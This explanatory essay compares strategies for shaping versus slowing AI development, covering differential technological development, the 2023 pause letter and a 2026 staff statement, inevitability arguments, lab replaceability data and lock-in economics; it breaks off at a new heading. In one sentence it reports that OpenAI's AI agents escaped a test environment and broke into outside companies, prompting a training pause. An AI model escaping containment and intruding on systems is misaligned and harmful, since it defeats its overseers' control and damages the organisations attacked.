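# Shaping AI early or slowing it down: how each strategy works and when

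## What does it mean to shape AI, and what does it mean to slow it?

Shaping and slowing are two strategies for influencing how artificial intelligence (AI) develops. People who favour shaping try to affect what kind of AI companies build, in what order and with what safeguards, without aiming to delay it. They tend to assume that progress will continue whatever they do, so influence goes to whoever builds useful and inspectable systems early. People who favour slowing try to delay advances in AI capability or the use of AI. They hold that safety research and public institutions need time that only restraint can provide. Most people in both camps want the benefits of advanced AI without a catastrophe. The dispute has become more urgent as AI companies hand more of their own research to their models.

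A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but is now long out of date. Developers train such a model by running a program that adjusts its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, to improve its output on a vast body of examples. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for completing tasks well. Deployment means putting the model to use, either by the public or inside the company that built it. Models take longer to spread through the economy, because hospitals, firms and schools have to decide to use them and then rearrange their work around them.

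Developers train and run AI models using computing power, or compute, and more compute generally gives a more capable model. Many proposals for slowing AI start with compute because it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which a regulator can find and count much more easily than ideas or code.

Alignment is harder to define. The researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Nielsen (2024) includes this definition among several others in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Journalists usually define misalignment instead. Nolan (2026) describes it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy.

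### Shaping, slowing, pausing and pacing

A rule that developers must watermark AI-generated images, so that people can tell them from photographs, is an example of shaping AI. The rule changes the product but delays it little, if at all.

Slowing AI means acting to delay advances in its capability or deployment. According to Nolan, in the summer of 2026 the U.S. government made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

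A pause halts a defined activity for a time or until a condition is met. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Pacing limits the rate of progress without halting it. One example would be an agreement among developers to cap how fast the compute used to create new models grows. OpenAI suggested something similar in 2023. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the word more broadly in *How to pace the US frontier*, to mean any control over when developers, in one country or worldwide, build AIs beyond a set level of capability. That definition would include a ten-year ban.

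Pausing and pacing are both ways of slowing AI, and shaping can slow it as a side effect, since extra safety tests take time. In practice, people don't always distinguish pausing from pacing. In late 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", while StanislavKrym (2026) announced it on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. By the definitions above, it was a pause, though it covered only one activity at one company.

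It was also a pause in training only. Customers kept the current Claude models, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. "Slow AI" can mean slowing any of four things: training, use inside the company, public release, or adoption by everybody else. A measure aimed at one may leave the others untouched. One of the models in OpenAI's July break-in was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a rule about public release would not have covered it. OpenAI afterwards restricted internal use by deactivating and encrypting the prototype and cutting off its own researchers' access. The U.S. government had acted on release through export controls. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply, but such a suspension does not by itself stop a developer from training a successor. A hospital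 that requires a doctor's signature on every AI diagnosis slows adoption but has no effect on frontier development.

Different worries about AI give reasons to slow different stages: training, release or adoption. Someone who fears that criminals will use a new model to break into computers has a reason to delay its release, but much less reason to care when training began. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that then do the same, has to focus on training and internal use, because that process could run for a long time inside a company that releases nothing. Someone worried about sudden job losses has a reason to want slower adoption. Slower training would help only indirectly, since existing models would keep spreading. These aims can conflict, because if a company holds back releases but keeps building, the public knows less about what it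 has.

### From relinquishment to differential development

The dispute is older than current AI. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that these fields would yield self-replicating products. They depended on ideas that anyone could copy, rather than on a mined material such as uranium, and companies were pursuing those ideas for profit. Joy considered building defensive shields but rejected them because he thought they could not be ready in time and would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. Joy admitted that verification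 would be difficult, especially where forbidden work was hard to tell from legitimate work. AI raises this problem because training runs for a dangerous model and a harmless one can use the same chips and much of the same code.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

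Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed something in between. His *Existential Risks* (2002) starts from a view close to Kurzweil's, that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can still affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order they arrive in. So Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers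 acquire the means of attack.

In 2002 Bostrom, who later warned about AI, put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies to accelerate. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could shorten the period between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it. Nielsen objects that this does not follow, because an early superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development, though he has come to think it at least plausible that such work is essential.

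In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom restated the principle that we should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", above all those that raise existential risk, and accelerate those that lower it. He also answered the objection that this cannot work because, as long as research goes on, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom calls this the technological completion conjecture. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects passages in which he argues that even if the conjecture is true, it could matter when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can change all of these.

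The principle alone does not settle whether to slow superintelligence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), an argument map of the book, lays out an argument for starting early. On this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is visibly under way, and an effort that begins earlier takes longer to finish because it starts from more primitive technology. Starting early therefore gives society a longer period of serious preparation. The argument needs both premises, and the second looks weak for an effort that is already far advanced, since nobody can now choose to start it from a more primitive base.

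Nielsen observes that people often shorten the principle to something like working on defensive technologies in preference to offensive ones, which leaves out the instruction to slow anything. The forum's entry on *Differential progress* explains that Bostrom originally offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole. That may be one reason for the omission, since it is easy to misread this as an alternative to slowing any technology at all.

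Others support both slowing risky technologies and speeding up protective ones, but give reasons for preferring one. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, surveys past attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers, and finds that none of the bans was fully effective. They tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people wanted it, and a single authority could decide and enforce the rules. They tended to fail when small groups could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as with the encryption software that the U.S. government tried to contain in the 1990s. Sandberg concludes that speeding up protective technologies deserves more investigation, but grants that slowing risky ones can be important. Training frontier AI takes enormous data centres, which favours control, but a great many people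 want the result and no single authority makes the decisions.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. House locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power did not end it, but plausibly delayed or stopped some kinds of reactor by making them too costly to develop, so whether a technology has "large commercial potential" depends partly on public sentiment. His deeper worry is about sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country behind it might feel freer to strike first. Bostrom has cited some forms of geoengineering as technologies to avoid, while other people see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Nielsen recommends that independent people regularly re-evaluate such judgements, which is sensible but gives a funder little guidance this year.

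### The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

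The request was narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market, as the institute explained nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. Much of the rest of the letter was about shaping AI. The signatories wanted research to turn towards making existing models more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, and they wanted watermarking and liability for harm. They did not specify a condition for ending the pause, but the institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

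All the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) are employees of frontier AI companies. The statement appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 names (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg. They argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

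The signatories asked only that the U.S. government back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They named no threshold, date or duration, and they did not ask any company to slow down now. Many of them "don't want a pause", Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan; they want the option of one. The next day the television station ABC7 blurred this distinction by running a CNN report under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented personally that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. But a person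 could consistently sign the 2026 statement while opposing every slowdown now proposed, which was not possible with the 2023 letter.

### A question that can be answered

It is more useful to ask which action by a given actor at a given time would lower risk or raise benefit more, and compared with what, than to ask whether the world should shape AI or slow it. No one is in a position to act on an answer to the second question.

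The options for shaping or slowing AI depend on who is acting. A chief executive can postpone a training run, a legislator can require an audit, and an engineer can mostly choose what to work on and for whom. Timing also matters. A six-month delay shortly before a dangerous capability arrives may help more than one several years earlier, or it may help less if nobody has useful safety work ready to do by then.

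Most of the disagreement is about the comparison with what would happen otherwise. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a technology that brings a small benefit to its inventors and their country but a larger harm to everybody. A largely altruistic inventor might still build it, reasoning that somebody else will otherwise, so the harm is coming anyway and they may as well collect the benefit. Building it adds no harm if the inventor is right about the others, but it causes or helps to cause the harm if the others would have held back, or are going ahead only because they expect this inventor to.

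## Would AI progress continue whatever any one actor did?

An inventor who says that somebody else will build a harmful technology anyway could mean that somebody will build it eventually, that it will arrive at about the same date whatever people do, or that it will be much the same technology, with the same dangers, whoever builds it. People who call AI progress inevitable often switch between these three claims, though the evidence for each is different.

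The case for shaping AI relies on the claim that advanced AI will come, because if people could prevent a dangerous capability altogether, that would often be better than preparing a safer version of it. The date does not have to be fixed, since a model that outsiders can inspect is worth having whether it comes in 2027 or 2035. But the case is weaker if AI's form is fixed, because then there is little left to shape. The case for slowing AI requires only that people can delay it. Someone can consistently think that advanced AI will come and that people can still change both its date and its form, in which case either strategy could work.

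### The argument that the future is already written

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, has published an unusually strong version of the inevitability argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now.

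Part of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. On this view, inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

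They also point to isolated societies that developed the same technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, Aztec and European civilisations had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs too had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that most inventors are replaceable. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would probably have got cheap aluminium from Héroult at about the same time. But these cases only suggest that one of several people working on a problem could have dropped out without much delaying the invention. They don't show what would happen if everyone working on it agreed to stop, because nobody in them tried that. They also include only technologies that people built, so we can't use them to estimate how often a feasible one went unbuilt.

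Barnett and colleagues claim that nobody can forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, but not that the date of its arrival is fixed. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. They also recommend hastening full automation and invite engineers to join them, which makes sense only if the date can move.

Barnett and colleagues claim that AI systems that replace workers will outcompete systems that assist them. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. If this is right, it will be harder to shape AI so that people keep their jobs. The claim matters less for other kinds of shaping. For example, a fully autonomous system can be easier or harder to inspect, and Barnett and colleagues give no reason to think that market competition will determine which.

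Luke Drago answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up, so he too has a product to build and people to hire. His best-known counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

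A defender of inevitability could say that this window is too short, since everyone has wheels now. Drago thinks such answers make the thesis unfalsifiable, because a defender can always decide whether a technology was decisive by looking at whether it spread. Still, it would be a stretch to apply the example of the wheel to AI.

 

Mesoamerican societies had no neighbours with carts to compete against, whereas AI companies watch one another week by week.

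Renewable energy is a better example. Governments paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and now both can. The technology changed even though the demand for energy remained. Drago also cites the history of AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. If choices like these sped up AI, people could also have slowed it by choosing differently.

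*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, accepts that where AI progress leads may already be settled, but argues that how we get there still matters. Britain, for example, was probably going to lose its empire in any case, but Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, while India's came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead. Speeding AI up leaves society less time to prepare, so anyone who does it should argue why the benefits justify losing that time.

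### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is much more common than people think. She lists valuable technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons, often by decades. Economic forces can be weak even when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

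One of her cases is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. A single agency controlled access to a huge drug market, and most of the people dying lived in poor countries, so commercial demand was weak relative to the number of deaths. The case shows that people can hold a technology back for decades, though doing so here may well have been a mistake.

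A voluntary pause did hold in gene splicing. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists observed it until they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and then replaced it with guidelines that still prohibited certain experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, the scientists themselves feared the harm, and waiting delayed their research by months without ending their careers.

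Countries have refrained from cloning humans for about a generation so far, and Grace points out that they did so without an explicit agreement. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a genuine counterexample, but they discount it because a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. That seems fair, since it is easier for leaders to give up a technology whose benefits would arrive long after they leave office.

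In the 1990s, the U.S. government tried to contain encryption by classifying the software as a munition and promoting the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in back door for the authorities. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption spread over the internet. Copying the software cost almost nothing, and people wanted it. Similarly, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

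Nuclear technology gives mixed evidence. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries were able to restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and that nuclear weapons are the real test because they have no substitute. Several countries built them, but governments abandoned most of the thirty-odd weapons programmes they undertook or considered, which kept the number of nuclear-armed countries small.

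It is hard to know how typical these cases are. History books cover arms races far more than weapons that nobody built, so people probably underestimate how common restraint is. But a list of abandoned projects will include some that engineers dropped because they cost too much or worked badly, and those are poor evidence that people can give up something that works.

Few organisations can build frontier AI, which makes it easier to slow down, but no other technology can replace it. Each step towards more capable AI also brings in money, whereas many abandoned projects would have taken a long time to produce an uncertain return. I think the history of abandoned technologies supports delaying AI much more strongly than giving it up permanently.

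 Grace warns against treating a delay that cannot last for ever as though it were no delay at all.

### How fast the leaders move and how closely others follow

A company is more replaceable if others could quickly reach the point where it stopped. Three sets of measurements from late 2026 give indirect evidence of how quickly they could.

The most dramatic evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

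Loss measures only part of a model's capability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Two broader capability indices do not show the same break, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

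There is also a mundane explanation for the break. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and within months benefited from two years of research and unused computing power. During those two years, the frontier kept advancing by other means, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If gw is right, a company that halts one line of work can later recover much of the lost ground, so the halt delays progress for less time than it lasts.

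The second measurement is how much AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based on an 11-week examination of internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

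Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. This is a small piece of evidence about replaceability, because Anthropic thinks its rivals do not yet know everything it knows and could use what they are missing.

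Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than double the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If each contributes one unit of growth a year and compute growth doesn't speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. Finding new methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments stays fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a labour multiple of roughly four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

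If this is right, a rival would need AI models about as useful for research as Anthropic's to replace it, and hiring more people would not be enough. A leader with such models might widen its lead, and its withdrawal would then matter more than it would have a few years ago.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, ongoing), a thread by a pseudonymous blogger, reads the same trend differently. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did only in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may just have been benefiting from the same methods a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support, since it finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. On this reading, the companies are highly replaceable over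 a year or so, because a breakthrough at one reaches the others.

The third measurement is the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so launch-day figures understate how far behind open models usually are. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

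When a closed model gains a new ability, its developer has perhaps three to five months before a model with a similar ability is available to everyone. Nobody can recall that model once it is released. The real lag may be longer, since companies can reach a score privately before they release a model. The lag might also grow if the leading companies stopped, because followers would have no newer products to learn from.

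### True of each company and false of all of them

Suppose one company leads and its nearest rival is three months behind, moving at the same speed. If the leader withdraws, the rival reaches the same point three months later and continues from there. The withdrawal therefore delays every later capability by three months at most, even if the leader stays out for ten years. If two companies are level at the front, the withdrawal of either causes almost no delay.

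If all the leading companies stopped together, the delay would last only until the best developer outside their agreement caught up. By Raschka's figures, an agreement among the American makers of closed models that left out the maker of Kimi could delay progress by about three months. An agreement that bound every developer able to continue would delay progress for as long as it held. Progress can therefore be impossible for any one company to stop, even if all the developers together could stop it.

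The three months also depend on the follower's speed. Raschka's figure means that the follower is now where the leader was 93 days ago. If AI assistance let the leader cover that ground at twice the follower's pace, the follower would need six months to catch up. But the follower could speed up if the leader withdrew and its researchers, customers and chips went to the follower.

Whether companies would want such an agreement depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Grace illustrates this with a two-player game. A player who builds loses one unit. A player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose ten. If neither builds, both get zero. The table gives a player's average payoff in the other cases.

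| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

With no risk of disaster, this is an ordinary arms race in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does. With these payoffs, that remains true up to a 45% chance of disaster. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best to copy the other, building if the other builds and holding off if not. At 100%, neither has a reason to build.

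Grace made up the numbers, so the thresholds don't apply to real AI. But the two kinds of game need different agreements. In the arms race, both players would gain from holding back together, but each would gain even more by cheating, so an agreement needs enforcement. In the copying game, each player is happy to hold back once it is sure the other will, so reliable information might be enough.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is what one would expect of a company that thinks it is replaceable. In September Amodei urged the industry to improve AI more slowly. Two months later, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press article, reported METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own speed. A company that would gladly slow down with the others may still see little use in slowing down alone, though critics can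 fairly call this convenient.

Even if others would build AI without a particular company, they might not replace its safety work. In another of Grace's models, a rival puts all its effort into capability and none into safety. A cautious player that puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. With a 7% chance that unsafe AI causes doom and a further 7% chance that it locks in a mediocre future, Grace finds that the cautious player should still put everything into safety. Taking the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the even chance of finishing first that the cautious player gives up.

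## Do early choices about a technology last?

A cautious developer's safety work can carry over to its rivals, as in Grace's model, but only if people keep using it after the developer loses its lead. Advocates of shaping AI often expect such work to last, because a technology is easier to influence while it is new. Early choices do last in some technologies, and economists have a fairly precise account of which ones.

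### Easy to change but hard to foresee

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main difficulty with influencing a technology early. While a technology is new, people can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

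His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Today everybody knows about the harms, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. People also develop an interest in a technology's survival and resist attempts to control it, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

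Collingridge thought that trying to predict a new technology's effects was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions they could correct cheaply and to keep several technical options open. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. A carmaker who had never imagined smog could not have set aside money to monitor it. Croy thinks people can predict effects to varying degrees. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, but people could foresee its effects much better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car.

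AI's effects seem to be partly foreseeable. People could foresee that models good at programming would also be good at breaking into computers, but predicting how models would affect schools or elections was much harder. The less people can foresee, the more reason they have to choose early measures that they can undo later.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become entrenched even when everybody chooses sensibly. He set out his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in 1989.

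Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B at once and keep it. There are two types of adopter. R types naturally prefer A, and S types naturally prefer B. They are equally common and arrive in random order. Both technologies improve with use, so a newcomer gets more from a technology that many people have already adopted. The payoffs are:

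| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S type | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r and s are the extra payoff that each earlier adopter adds. The other terms are natural preferences, with aR greater than bR and bS greater than aS.

An S type will give up B for A once A's payoff is at least as high, which happens when

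nA − nB ≥ (bS − aS) / s

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the S type's preference gap divided by the return per adopter. Once A's lead reaches that level, both types choose A, so every new arrival adds to the lead. This is lock-in, when an early choice has become too hard to reverse. By the same reasoning, B locks in once its lead reaches (aR − bR) / r.

Suppose the preference gap is 10 and the return per adopter is 0.5 for both types. An S type who takes A loses 10 but gains 0.5 for every adopter by which A is ahead, so the loss and gain cancel out at a lead of 20. If people switch when the loss and gain are equal, lock-in happens at a lead of exactly 20.

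Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A's chance of winning from a lead of k is therefore the average of its chances from k − 1 and k + 1, so it rises in a straight line as k increases. The chance is zero when A is 20 behind and 100% when A is 20 ahead, so in between it is (20 + k)/40. A has a 50% chance from a level start and a 62.5% chance from a lead of 5.

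When the two technologies start level, one locks in after 400 adoptions on average. Extending a technology's lead by 5 raises its chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points, whether this happens after ten adoptions or 300, unless one side has nearly won. After lock-in, changing the outcome quickly becomes expensive. When A is 100 ahead, even an S type gets 40 more from A than from B, so anyone hoping to revive B would have to pay each new S type more than 40. The model therefore gives a strong reason to act before lock-in, but much less reason to act as early as possible.

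A small lead also matters much less when the two types are not equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, contains the formula for this case. If 55% of arrivals naturally prefer A, then A wins about 98% of the time when the two start level, and about 95% of the time even if B starts 5 ahead. If most developers lean slightly against a safety measure, a few early adopters will probably not be enough for it to win.

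Without increasing returns, an early lead would not matter, because each type of adopter would keep choosing its favourite technology and the market would end up split about evenly. Arthur also notes that if the benefits of further adoption run out, the two technologies can share the market.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that Arthur left out much of what businesses do to escape a bad choice. In his model, adopters cannot wait, and nobody owns either technology. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they take an example of Arthur's in which A is better for the first adopter but B is better once many people have adopted it, and they imagine A and B as two towns competing for firms. If 100 firms will eventually come, a landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting the early ones, but a landowner in town B could spend up to 2,090, enough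 to outbid the landowner in the worse town.

This is a good reply for products whose owners collect most of the benefit. It is less reassuring for AI safety, because much of the benefit of safety goes to people who neither buy nor sell the model, and no owner can charge them for it.

### The typewriter dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon introduced designs that could not jam in the same way. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

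David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which people first learned on Remington's layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists found it hard to relearn, so manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. David thought the industry had standardised on the wrong system. He cited U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard worked so much faster that they repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

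Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy study at the headquarters of Dvorak International, and they describe it in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for Reason magazine. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and gave another 18 extra training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%, but the experimenters measured the two groups differently. They averaged the QWERTY group's first four tests to get its starting speed, which cut that group's measured improvement almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

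In a more careful government study in the 1950s, ten typists retrained on Dvorak. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds, and then improved more slowly than a matched group training on QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that QWERTY "is about as good a design as any alternative".

Nobody seems to have good evidence of a much better keyboard, but the early choice of QWERTY still lasted. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, shows that Sholes had chosen well for his own machine. Kay counted how often a typist copying out *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would strike two neighbouring typebars in a row, which could jam them. This would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY and about once every 14 with an alphabetical keyboard. People still use QWERTY even though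 modern keyboards have no typebars to jam.

QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an early choice can survive for 150 years when the alternatives are at best slightly better, but not that it can survive a much better one. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

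A safety measure that places very little burden on AI developers might similarly last for decades through inertia, but developers will probably drop one that makes models noticeably slower or less useful once a rival model without it becomes popular.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that lock-in need not be bad. He used the term to mean only that a market will stay where it is until something outside disturbs it. He also argued that if choices are going to be hard to reverse, governments should try to delay the market's commitment until people know more about the options. He grants that waiting has drawbacks and is worthwhile only if useful information arrives fast enough. Lasting early choices can therefore be a reason to slow a technology down as well as a reason to shape it early.

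### Which parts of AI last?

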